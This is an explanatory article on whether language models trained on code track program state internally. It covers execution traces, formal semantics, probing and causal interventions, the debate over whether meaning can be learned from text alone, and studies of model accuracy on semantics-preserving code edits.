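# Program state and execution semantics inside models trained on code

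## Program state, execution traces and probes

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Many current models are trained on very large collections of source code as well as prose, and they can write programs, repair them and often predict correctly what a program will print. When a computer runs a program, it changes the values of variables step by step, and most of those values never appear in the program's text. Researchers disagree on whether a model trained only on text computes these values inside its network or relies on similarities to code in its training data. They discuss the question using ideas and a few terms from programming language theory and from the study of how neural networks work internally.

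### One short program and its trace

This Python program adds up a list of numbers:

```python
nums = [3, 5, 6]
total = 0
for n in nums:
    total = total + n
print(total)
```

The third and fourth lines form a loop that sets `n` to each number in the list in turn and runs the indented line once for each. The table follows one run, and each row gives the values just after Python runs the line in the second column. Numbers in bold do not appear in the program's text.

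| Step | Line just run | `nums` | `n` | `total` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `nums = [3, 5, 6]` | [3, 5, 6] | none yet | none yet |
| 2 | `total = 0` | [3, 5, 6] | none yet | 0 |
| 3 | `for n in nums:` | [3, 5, 6] | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | `total = total + n` | [3, 5, 6] | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | `for n in nums:` | [3, 5, 6] | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | `total = total + n` | [3, 5, 6] | 5 | **8** |
| 7 | `for n in nums:` | [3, 5, 6] | 6 | **8** |
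| 8 | `total = total + n` | [3, 5, 6] | 6 | **14** |
| 9 | `print(total)` | [3, 5, 6] | 6 | **14** |

The program's five lines produce nine steps in the table, which omits a final visit to the `for` line, when the list is exhausted and nothing changes. The values 8 and 14 exist only while the program runs. The 3 that `total` holds after step 4 does appear in the program's text, but only as an item in the list, not as the value of `total`.

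A program state is the values of all variables at one moment of a run, so each row of the table is one state. One strand of this research uses programs that steer a robot around a grid, where the state consists of the robot's position and surroundings. A program's execution trace is the sequence of states it passes through on a given input. A different input gives a different trace. With `[10, 1]` in the first line, for example, `total` goes from 0 to 10 to 11. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, follow a tradition in programming-language theory that identifies the meaning of a program with the collection of all its traces.

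### Rules that fix the trace

A formal semantics is a set of exact rules that specify what each construct of a programming language does to the program state. In a small-step semantics, each rule describes one elementary step of execution. Plotkin (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Operational Semantics*, a text that goes back to lecture notes of 1981, gives the classic account. He writes σ (sigma) for the state, which he calls the store and treats as a function from variables to numbers. The expression σ[m/x] stands for the same store after the variable x has received the value m, while every other variable keeps the value it had. With x for the variable, his rule for assignment is:

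```
   ⟨e, σ⟩ →* ⟨m, σ⟩
 ----------------------
 ⟨x := e, σ⟩ → σ[m/x]
```

The condition is above the line and the consequence is below it. Angle brackets pair the part of the program that still has to run with the current store, and `:=` is assignment, like Python's `=`. The rule means that if evaluating the expression e in the store σ gives the number m, in any number of steps, then one step of executing `x := e` sets x to m and leaves the rest of σ unchanged.

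Step 6 of the table is an instance of this rule. Before it, `n` is 5 and `total` is 3. The expression `total + n` evaluates to 3 + 5 and then to 8, so m is 8 and the new store is σ[8/total]. Plotkin's little language stores only whole numbers, and a Python list needs a wider range of values, but the rule does not change.

Whoever writes the semantic rules chooses what counts as one step. Plotkin gives the example of a three-line program that swaps two variables using a third. An abstract machine that counts every operation on its stacks as a step needs eleven transitions to run it, while his own rules need three, one for each assignment. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses smaller steps than Plotkin, counting each simplification of the right-hand side separately before the value enters the state. Its rules and Plotkin's give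 the same state after a completed assignment. Researchers looking for a trace inside a network first have to decide which step size to look for.

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot formalised in the late 1970s, runs a program on simplified values in a way that ensures the simplified result never contradicts the true one. Jin and Rinard illustrate it by replacing every whole number with its sign: −, 0 or +. Signs are enough for multiplication, since a negative times a positive is always negative. Addition can lose information, because a positive plus a negative can have any sign, and the method then has to return "unknown". The summing loop avoids this problem because it adds only positive numbers. `total` starts at 0, becomes + after the first number and stays + as more are added, which shows without any arithmetic that the program prints a positive number.

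An abstraction that keeps only the signs of numbers needs a separate symbol for zero. Cousot points out in *A Formal Introduction to Abstract Interpretation* that if 0 counted as positive, the rule "positive times negative is negative" would make 0 × −1 negative, although the product is 0, which would count as positive. Such simplifications matter for experiments on language models because researchers seldom test for a complete program state. They test for a coarser feature, such as the direction the robot faces.

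### Inside the model

A language model receives text as tokens, which are short chunks such as `total`, `=` or `5`. At each position in a training text, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This objective doesn't refer to variables or states, but the correct next token can depend on a state. For example, if a programmer has written the output in a comment after the last line, the token to predict is `14`.

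Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every vector, partly with information from the vectors of earlier tokens (a mechanism called attention) and partly by a further calculation on each vector separately. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. In Jin and Rinard's small model, which has 350 million parameters, a hidden state has 1,024 numbers. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last token's hidden state after the final layer. A forward pass is one run of the network from the input to the prediction of one next token. To produce a longer answer, software appends the chosen token to the input and starts another pass.

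Hidden state and program state sound alike and are quite different things. An experimenter can copy a hidden state out of the computer's memory, whereas a program state belongs to a run of the program that, while the model reads the code, nobody is carrying out. There is also an awkward mismatch of length. The fourth line of the summing program stands in the text once and runs three times, so the same few tokens correspond to three program states. Researchers can avoid this with straight-line programs, in which every instruction runs exactly once. Jin and Rinard's robot programs are all of this kind, and the summing program has a straight-line version too:

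```python
total = 0
total = total + 3
total = total + 5
total = total + 6
print(total)
```

Programmers call this unrolling the loop. Now the end of each line matches one program state.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train, after the language model's own training is over, to predict some property from the model's hidden states. For the unrolled program, they would generate a few thousand similar programs with different numbers, run each one in Python, and record the value of `total` after every line. They would then feed the same text to the model and save the hidden state at the end of every line after a chosen layer, pairing each state with the true value of `total` at that point. They would train the classifier on most of these pairs, leaving the language model unchanged, and test it on programs it was not trained on.

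The usual probe is a linear classifier. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, write theirs as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, W is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer, and b holds one constant per answer. Each row of W gives a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The main reason to prefer a linear classifier is that it can do little computation of its own.

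A probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline, the score that a method without access to the supposed information would reach. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines an experimenter who obtains 87.8 and doesn't know whether that is high or low. Suppose a probe has to output whether `total` is positive. In the table above, `total` has a value in eight rows and is positive in six of them, so always answering "positive" scores 75% without any model. Researchers also use probes trained on networks with random parameters as a baseline, and Belinkov reports that even these networks yield a good deal of information.

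Recent work on code also checks probe results against controls. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe on the small open model Qwen3-4B predicted whether the program the model was about to write would be correct. The researchers measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe's AUC fell only slightly, to 0.842, when they removed the linear effect of prompt length. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, presumably because longer tasks tend to be harder. The gap between these two figures is the evidence that the hidden states carry information about correctness beyond prompt length. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), the researchers retrained their probes on shuffled labels to check that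 the signal did not come from the probes themselves, though that concern needs more than a single check.

A property is decodable when a probe predicts it from hidden states better than a stated baseline. This does not show that the model uses the property. As Belinkov stresses, researchers train the probe separately from the model, and the probe's score does not depend on the model's predictions. A network could encode the value of `total` in a form that a probe reads easily, yet produce its answer without using that value.

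To find out whether the model uses the value, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change a hidden state during a forward pass and check whether the output changes as predicted. For example, `total` is 8 at the end of the unrolled program's third line. In a second program, identical except that it first adds 4 instead of 3, `total` is 9 at the same point. Researchers can run the model on both programs, copy the hidden state at that point from the second run into the first, and let the remaining layers finish. If the model continues its calculation from that hidden state, the predicted output changes from 14 to 15. If it stays at 14, the model may be ignoring the value, but it may also keep a second copy somewhere the researchers did not change, so a null result is harder to interpret than a positive one.

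Experiments on ordinary language give mixed evidence on whether models use the information that probes can read. Belinkov describes one in which Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe to adjust a model's hidden states, which improved its subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties that probes could read, such as parts of speech, and found that removing a property with a high probing score did not always cause a large loss in the model's performance.

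Chen and colleagues apply both methods to short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. At every layer, they train a probe to predict the answer from the hidden state. They also transplant that state into a forward pass on a prompt that contains the question without the code, and let the remaining layers produce a digit. In the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe succeeded on average 10.7 layers before the transplant did, a gap of about 38% of the network's depth. Across sixteen models, the gap ranged from 24% to 42%. A probe can therefore often read the answer from a hidden state that the model's later layers cannot yet turn into an answer on their own. The result covers only final answers, not intermediate values such as the 8. The transplant is also a demanding test, because in a normal run the later layers can still draw on the code.

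### Executing and recognising

Suppose a model reads the summing program with the list `[3, 5, 6]` and outputs 14. It could have updated the state line by line, from 0 to 3, then 8, then 14. It could also have recognised an idiom, a stretch of code so common in training data that its result can be guessed without execution. Code that starts a variable at zero, loops over a list and adds each item is almost always computing a sum, so a model that has learned this only needs to add the items. It can add them in any order, and if it adds 3 and 6 first, it never computes the value 8. Both methods give 14, so the output alone doesn't show which one the model used.

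If the fourth line is changed to `total = n - total`, the program still looks much like a sum, but Python prints 4, because the updates give 3 − 0 = 3, 5 − 3 = 2 and 6 − 2 = 4. A model that relies on the loop's appearance still outputs 14. With a one-item list such as `[5]`, the edited program prints 5, which is also the sum, so the test could not distinguish such a model from one that tracks the updates. Thimmaiah and colleagues keep the program unchanged and edit the rules of the language, for example by stating that `+` now means subtraction. Under that rule the original five lines print −14.

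A model may execute the unusual parts of a program and recognise the rest. The literature contains three main views. The first, which Jin and Rinard trace to the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), is that text alone cannot teach what programs mean, so a model that has learned only from text reproduces its surface statistics, however fluent its output. Thimmaiah and colleagues defend a second view, closer to how current systems behave, that models tend to recognise familiar code and fall back on what its symbols usually mean, even when given different rules. Jin and Rinard argue that training a model to predict the next token can lead it to track program state.

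The three camps interpret the evidence from probes differently, and they disagree about whether models use the states that probes find. They also expect different results when someone changes the rules of a language. A mathematical dispute concerns what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute in principle when a trace may be of any length. A practical dispute concerns whether training on code also helps a model follow ordinary prose in which things change, such as a story about what each of several boxes contains.

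## The view that program text alone cannot teach what programs mean

The claim that program text cannot teach what programs mean comes from a wider argument about human language. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a paper on natural language understanding, Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. They were thinking of models such as BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards, but they hold that the amount of text makes no difference.

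### Form, meaning and intent

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use them. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. Intents concern something outside language, which can be abstract, such as a bank account or a computer file system. Expressions also have a conventional meaning that stays constant across contexts, and Bender and Koller require this to have an interpretation too, for example a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world.

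Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings, so its training data contains only form. They define meaning as a relation between form and something that is not form, and argue that a learner given only one side of this relation has too little information to work out the other. Most of the dispute concerns this last step, which they support mainly with thought experiments.

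In the best-known thought experiment behind this view, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only reply with something B used to say on similar occasions, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help.

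The story supports two claims, that the octopus could not pick out a coconut placed in front of it and that its messages would eventually reveal its lack of understanding. Someone can accept the first and doubt the second, because giving good advice about sticks and bears requires only producing the right text. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear emergency, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!", but one reply from a 2019 model is poor evidence about what text can teach. Their more general reason for the second claim is that people constantly form new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This assumes that a learner without meaning can only memorise, which their critics deny.

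Bender and Koller's second thought experiment is about Java. A Java program, once compiled and run, is a function from inputs to outputs, and they take the meaning of Java to be the set of all pairs of a program and its function. They imagine training a language model of any type, for any length of time, on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The model sees only the code, without a compiler or sample inputs and outputs, and is then asked to execute a program. They call this test "ridiculous" because, they argue, the training data contain no information about how to run a program.

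Code is a cleaner case than the coconut example because one can check an answer without first settling what the programmer had in mind. But it is also a weaker case for the general argument, because a program's output, unlike a coconut, is usually text. The output that is supposed to be missing from the text can therefore appear in the same file as the program.

### What "text alone" excludes

Before Bender and Koller's paper appeared, colleagues objected that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a program gives the expected result for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that unit tests give a learner a weak kind of interaction data, and that it might conceivably learn what Java means from them, but only if the human developer has equipped it to identify and interpret unit tests. They add that such a learner has partial grounding as well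 as form, where grounding means a connection between symbols and what the symbols are about.

In Python, a test for the summing program could look like this:

```python
def add_up(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        total = total + n
    return total

assert add_up([3, 5, 6]) == 14
```

An `assert` statement stops the program with an error if its condition is false, and since programmers keep tests that pass, the number after `==` is nearly always right. This makes the condition about special equipment hard to defend. The token after `==` is `14`, and a network that works out the sum will predict it better than one that doesn't, so the objective rewards computing the value whether or not the network represents the line as a test. However, the test doesn't supply the intermediate 8, and a model that recognises the idiom could predict 14 without computing that value.

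Real collections of code contain much more of this kind. Programmers write the printed result in a comment beside the line that prints it. Tutorials reproduce interactive sessions, in which each command is followed by the interpreter's output. Reference manuals describe in English what each operator does. Bender and Koller repeat the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's point that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. Similarly, a manual that explains `+` in English is just more form to a learner who knows neither English nor Python. But a learner who also has thousands of worked results is better off than one with only the dictionary, because the results limit what the manual's sentences can mean.

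"Text alone" can therefore mean two things. It can mean that the training data consist of characters, in which case unit tests are part of the text, and Bender and Koller concede that the meaning of Java might then be learnable. It can also mean text with every trace of execution removed, as in the Java thought experiment. Bender and Koller's conclusion may well hold there, but few trained models fit that description. Even Jin and Rinard, whose robot experiments are the main empirical reply to this view, put input and output grids in front of every training program. Training for the most capable current models departs further from text alone. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, point out that developers now routinely add a training stage based on human preference judgments, which raw text doesn't contain. Running a model's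 programs and rewarding it when they pass their tests goes further, because the training signal then comes from the interpreter.

### How much assertions can teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, study mathematically whether unlimited unit tests would be enough to teach a learner what programs mean. Their learner can access meaning only through assertions. It may pick any two expressions and any context, meaning the text to the left and right of the expression, and ask whether the two have the same value there. The answer is always correct. A model trained on a real corpus can't choose which tests programmers write. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues give their learner this advantage deliberately, because whatever is impossible for it is also impossible for a learner that only reads a sample of assertions.

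The standard of success is what they call emulation. A language is one of a class of possible languages, and the learner doesn't know in advance which. It has two parts, both ordinary computer programs. The first, μ (mu), turns an expression into some representation and may ask as many questions as it likes before it stops. The second, δ (delta), receives two representations and a context κ (kappa) and decides whether the expressions are equal there, without asking anything. The learner emulates the class if, for every language in it, every context, and every two expressions e and e′ that are valid in that context,

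```
e and e′ have the same value in κ   ⇔   δ(μ(e), μ(e′), κ) = true
```

Merrill and colleagues prove that such a learner exists for languages with strong transparency, which means that an expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Take a language of whole numbers and `+`. To represent `2+6`, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals `2+6`. It stops at the first match, `8`, and stores that string's position in the list. For `5+3` it stops at the same position. Two expressions are equal exactly when their stored positions are equal, and by transparency this holds in every context. The search always ends, because in the worst case it reaches the expression itself. It would be impractically slow for long expressions, but the theorem is only about what is computable.

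Almost no widely used programming language has this property. In Python, the value of `x + 6` depends on whether an earlier line set `x` to 2 or to 20. In the unrolled summing program, `total` stands for 0, 3, 8 and 14 in turn. Under strong transparency, a function cannot even have local variables.

For the negative result, the 2021 paper constructs a class of languages that look like Python and contain programs of this form:

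```python
def leq() -> bool:
    return 7 < M
print(leq())
```

Any other whole number n can take the place of 7, and a second version of each program ends with `print(True)`. Everything has its usual Python meaning except `M`, which stands for a value m, either a whole number or infinity, that differs from language to language and appears nowhere in the text. The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` so that δ can determine, for each n, whether they are equal.

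Suppose m is infinity, so that `leq()` is always true. The learner asks about some values of n, say 3, 10 and 500, is told each time that `leq()` equals `True`, and stops. If m had been 501, the answers would have been the same, so μ would have produced the same representations. But the two languages differ at n = 501, which is less than infinity but not less than 501. Since δ receives the same input in both cases, it gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of the languages. Asking more questions doesn't help, because there is always a larger m that fits all the answers so far, so no learner can emulate the whole class.

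Merrill and colleagues take this to strengthen Bender and Koller's claim, and they compare m to a cryptographic key that an agent needs to understand the language. The proof is correct, but it shows less about languages with variables than it may seem to. As they acknowledge, the problem disappears if the learner knows m. Under their definition, a learner can emulate any single language whose values a computer can work out. The problem also disappears if n has an upper limit, because the learner can then halve the range with each question, so ten questions are enough for n up to 1,000. The learner fails when it faces an infinite family of languages that agree on every finite set of observations, and a human programmer who could see only test results would fail too. Python has no such hidden constant, and if it had one, the manual would state it. The standard also allows no mistakes, so a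 learner that was wrong about one program in a billion would fail it. The paper leaves open whether the result would hold under a probabilistic definition.

So the theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not determine how well networks do in practice. The evidence on that partly favours the sceptics. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) found that language models trained on assertion-like text learned to emulate a strongly transparent artificial language, but did worse when the language was changed just enough to break its transparency. This drop in accuracy does not show that learning such a language is impossible, since context-dependent values may just be harder to learn.

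### Meaning from probabilities

One reply to Bender and Koller does not rely on assertions. People choose what to write partly according to what is true, so the probabilities of texts carry some information about what the texts mean. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) use this idea to prove that entailment can be extracted from a model that gives the exact probability of every text. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true.

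The simplest case assumes speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. If x and y are sentences and p(xy) is the probability of a text that begins with x and continues with y, then x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx). For example, John has either one cat or two, with equal probability, and the language has only the sentences "at least one" and "at least two". (The example leaves out the end-of-text marker that the full definition includes.) A speaker who knows John has one cat always says "at least one", while a speaker who knows he has two says each sentence half the time. The texts "at least two, at least one" and "at least two, at least two" both have probability 1/8, so "at least two" entails "at least one". The text "at least one, at least two" also has probability 1/8, but "at least one, at least one" has probability 5/8, so "at least one" does not entail "at least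 two".

The paper proves a similar equation for more realistic speakers, who try to be informative and brief, but the equation is hard to apply. The researchers estimate that reading entailments from simple counts of sentences in a corpus would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A neural network might generalise from less, but the equation requires the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row, and training on ordinary text does little to make a network's estimate of that probability accurate.

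Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. On standard collections of sentence pairs, it separated entailment from non-entailment better than chance but far from perfectly, and the separation was generally clearer with better language models. The theory predicts that people rarely write what they have already implied, so entailed sentences should be less likely, but the models gave them a higher probability. Real writers repeat and explain themselves. In books, news and reviews, at least about one sentence in a thousand followed from the sentences just before it. Under the theory, at most about one in 100,000 should have.

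This is decent evidence that next-word prediction picks up something about meaning, but it counts against the proposed explanation of why. Sceptics can also fairly reply that the researchers needed labelled examples to discover which way the score ran, so the probabilities alone didn't show how to read them. Code could contain similar traces of meaning even without tests or outputs. For example, a programmer who has just written `x = 0` will seldom write `y = 10 / x` on the next line, because the program would crash. Such patterns constrain what `=` and `/` can mean, but they are much less informative than a printed result.

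### Meaning as relations among symbols

A different reply rejects Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a concept gets its meaning mostly from its role among other concepts. People understand "justice" without an object to point to, and they can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. A postage stamp made of glass, or one that existed only online, would still be a stamp because of its relation to payment, letters and delivery. On this account, the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, such as what one looks like. A model can learn these roles from text because human concepts produced the text, much as a physicist can build a theory of gravity from the movement of the moon.

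Bender and Koller had already argued that a relation between form and some deeper structure of form is not meaning, because calling it meaning ignores that people use language to convey intents. Piantadosi and Hill reply that Bender and Koller assume, without demonstrating it, that reference is the key to meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that whether language models capture meaning depends on whether meaning is only reference or also includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way in which a word presents its object.

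For code, the disagreement becomes quite small. A language with only `true`, `false`, `and`, `or` and `not` can be read in the usual way, or with the meanings of `true` and `false` swapped and those of `and` and `or` swapped too. Every correct assertion that two expressions are equal stays correct after the swap. For instance, `true and false` equals `false` on both readings. No collection of tests can show which reading the programmers had in mind, but a learner can predict every printed result without knowing. The definition of emulation ignores the difference because it concerns only which expressions are equal. A sceptic who holds that meaning requires reference can say that the learner still lacks something, but what it lacks does not affect any program's output.

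Other critics accept that meaning requires reference but propose another way for models to acquire it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), as summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), argue that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without ever having perceived it because their community has a history of using the name, and that language models may inherit reference from the same community. Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy published a rejoinder in 2026. The question remains unsettled. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

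Evidence from trained models doesn't automatically settle the dispute, because both sides can explain it. Researchers can align word representations learned separately from two languages, without being told which words correspond, and use them to translate. Piantadosi and Hill treat this as evidence for the conceptual-role view of meaning, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from matches between independently learned representations. Bender and Koller considered the same technique in 2020 and concluded that, if it became accurate, it would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

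The newest formal limit on learning from text leaves programs mostly untouched. Cheng and Cotterell start from the uncertainty that remains about a speaker's intended meaning M after a listener has the utterance U. They split it into two parts, where C is the context:

```
H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)
```

The first term on the right remains even for a listener who knows the context, and only the context can resolve the second. The larger the total, the lower the limit on how often anyone can recover the meaning from the utterance, regardless of a model's size or how much text it was trained on. In a test on about 900,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which had a dropped pronoun, six models did barely better than a simple rule at identifying the intended pronoun.

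If a program takes no input, its text determines the whole trace. When M is the result of the run, the uncertainty is therefore zero and the bound sets no limit. The bound does apply if M is what the programmer wanted, since `total = n - total` might be a typing mistake. It also applies to programs that read a file or user input, because the text doesn't determine those values.

### What could count against each version

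If meaning is by definition a link to intents or physical things, no experiment on a text-trained model can refute the view, and only an argument about the definition could. Accurate output would not refute it, as the translation case shows, and neither would orderly hidden states, which Bender and Koller say lack interpretations.

The Java version implies that a model trained on code without results cannot run new programs, which an experiment could in principle test. The training corpus would have to exclude tests, printed outputs and explanatory comments, which rules out ordinary commercial models. To find out whether the model can execute programs, researchers would also have to ask it for outputs, and they would probably need to show it a few examples first or train a probe on correct values. Either step supplies some of the information that the corpus was meant to lack. A fair experiment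 would therefore give the same examples to a network that had not been trained on the code. If the model trained on the code needed far fewer examples to predict the results of unfamiliar programs, it must have learned something about execution from the code.

No trained model can refute the assertion theorem, but one could show that it matters little in practice. The evidence would come from testing a model on a language in which names change their value, using programs longer than any in training. Good accuracy would mean that the network had learned the right rule from finite evidence, even though the theorem guarantees that some other rule fits the same evidence.

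Jin and Rinard test a narrower version of this view, that a model trained to predict text has no internal counterpart to the program's states. Probes give direct evidence about this claim, as long as the probe doesn't compute those states itself. Piantadosi and Hill's position also requires evidence from inside the model, because they argue that what a model means by a symbol can be determined only from the relations among its internal states, not from its training data or architecture.

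## The view that models recognise familiar code instead of executing it

A model may have learned from text what programs do but still not work through a program when it reads one. Proponents of the recognition view accept that models often predict outputs correctly, but attribute this to resemblance to code in the training data, such as familiar names, a familiar layout, or the usual purpose of a certain kind of loop. Some of their evidence comes from experiments that change a language's rules. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) concludes that models in this setting still rely heavily on patterns from their training. Most of the evidence comes from edits that change a program's appearance but not its meaning.

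### Why recognition is usually enough

Training rewards the right next token however the network arrives at it, and in ordinary code the network can often predict that token with less computation than execution would take. Programmers choose names that describe results, so a reader can tell that `is_even` returns `False` for 7 without looking at the function's body. Programmers also reuse the same few kinds of loop, which a network can learn to recognise. As long as these shortcuts give the same answer as the full calculation, the training objective does not favour the calculation.

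A model that recognises an idiom, such as a summing loop, can predict the right output even for inputs it has never seen. Only unusual code would reveal that the model is recognising the program instead of executing it, so researchers rewrite programs to look unusual while still doing the same thing.

### The same program in two forms

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, illustrate their edits with a function that adds up the even numbers in a list. A shorter function with the same result is:

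```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total = total + n
    return total
```

One of their edits replaces a variable name such as `total` throughout with a random string like `uoWIfiQc`. Others write a comparison the other way round, swap the two branches of an `if`-`else` statement and negate its condition, or turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop. The last edit, partial unrolling, starts from the `while` version and moves the final pass out of the loop. Applied to the function above, it gives:

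```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(nums) - 1:
        if nums[i] % 2 == 0:
            total = total + nums[i]
        i = i + 1
    if i < len(nums):
        if nums[i] % 2 == 0:
            total = total + nums[i]
    return total
```

With the list `[3, 4, 6]`, `total` starts at 0 and holds 0, 4 and 10 after the three passes, in both the original and the unrolled version. In the unrolled version, the `while` loop makes the first two passes and the copy of the loop body below it makes the third. Renaming matters even less, because the assignment rule in a formal semantics works for any variable name. A machine applying such rules would return 10 for every form. It would do slightly more work on the unrolled one, which also keeps the counter `i` and compares it with the length of the list.

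A program's output depends only on its meaning and its input. If an edit preserves both but changes the model's answer, something other than correct execution caused the change.

### What the edits do to accuracy

In an early test using code completion, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024, *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*) edited correct solutions to programming problems, cut the original and edited versions at the same place, and had ten models of the time, including Llama 2 and StarCoder, complete both. Their measure is roughly the share of problems where one version's completion passed unit tests and the other's failed. Depending on the model and the problem set, reordering independent statements changed the outcome in 5% to 13% of cases, renaming variables in 12% to 29%, and swapping the branches of an `if` statement in 16% to 33%. Larger models were generally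 less affected. The recognition view would predict the small effect of reordering, because reordered code still looks normal.

One of StarCoder's failures looks very much like recognition. The program finds the best path through a triangle of numbers by adding to each number the larger of the two below it. When the condition tested whether the left number was larger, StarCoder correctly added the left number. When Hooda and colleagues reversed the condition, StarCoder still added the left number, which was now the smaller. They also found that `>` appears 3.8 times as often as `<=` in StarCoder's training data. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered accuracy by 16.9 points, while the opposite replacement lowered it by 1.5. Two other pairs of operators showed the same asymmetry, though three pairs in one model are a small sample.

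Orvalho and Kwiatkowska asked models to predict programs' outputs, which tests execution more directly than asking them to complete programs. The first version of their study tests six open models with at most 8 billion parameters on 479 contest programs from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and the 800 short Python functions in CRUXEval. Editing the programs barely changed average accuracy. No edit lowered any model's accuracy by more than 8 points, and unrolling loops changed it by between −8 and +2 points.

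Answers to individual programs were much less stable. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 62% of the LiveCodeBench programs in their original form and 93% in at least one of the six forms. But six forms give a model at least six chances, and the researchers let most models try again after a wrong answer, for up to five rounds. The right baseline for the 93% would be the share of programs solved with an equal number of attempts at the original form.

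A later version of the study, with nine models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, reports drops of up to 70%, with some of the largest among the strongest models. Chen and colleagues cite the study as finding that loop unrolling, which hardly mattered in the first version, reduces accuracy the most. The scoring may explain this result, because unrolling works only on programs that contain a suitable loop. If a score counts correct answers over the whole benchmark, every program without such a loop lowers it, and even a model that executed code perfectly would appear to fail.

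Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also read the explanations that six models gave for their LiveCodeBench answers. The share of correct predictions that rested on flawed reasoning ranged from 13% for Qwen2.5-Coder to 61% for Llama 3.2. The researchers' standard for sound reasoning was, if anything, generous. GraniteCode first predicted `True` for a program that checks whether "a" is the acronym of "an" and "apple". When told this was wrong, it switched to `False`, the only answer left, and explained that the first letters of the two words are "an". The first letters are actually "aa", but the researchers still counted the reasoning as sound. In another case, SemCoder misdescribed what a function was for, but then stepped through its lines in writing and reached the correct result, so the written execution overrode its wrong guess.

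Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) ran a broader test on CRUXEval with fourteen models in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* They renamed variables, using names that are common in real projects but unlikely to fit the context. Separately, they restructured the code by swapping operands and blocks, exchanging `for` and `while` loops, and inserting code with no effect. They also tested the original programs on new inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs for six of the models. The figures for new inputs cover only the 684 programs that had ten new inputs available.

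| Model | Original | Renamed | Restructured | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 93.9 | 87.9 | 96.6 |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6 | 66.1 | 57.9 | 65.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 66.1 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 14B | 48.9 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 47.8 |

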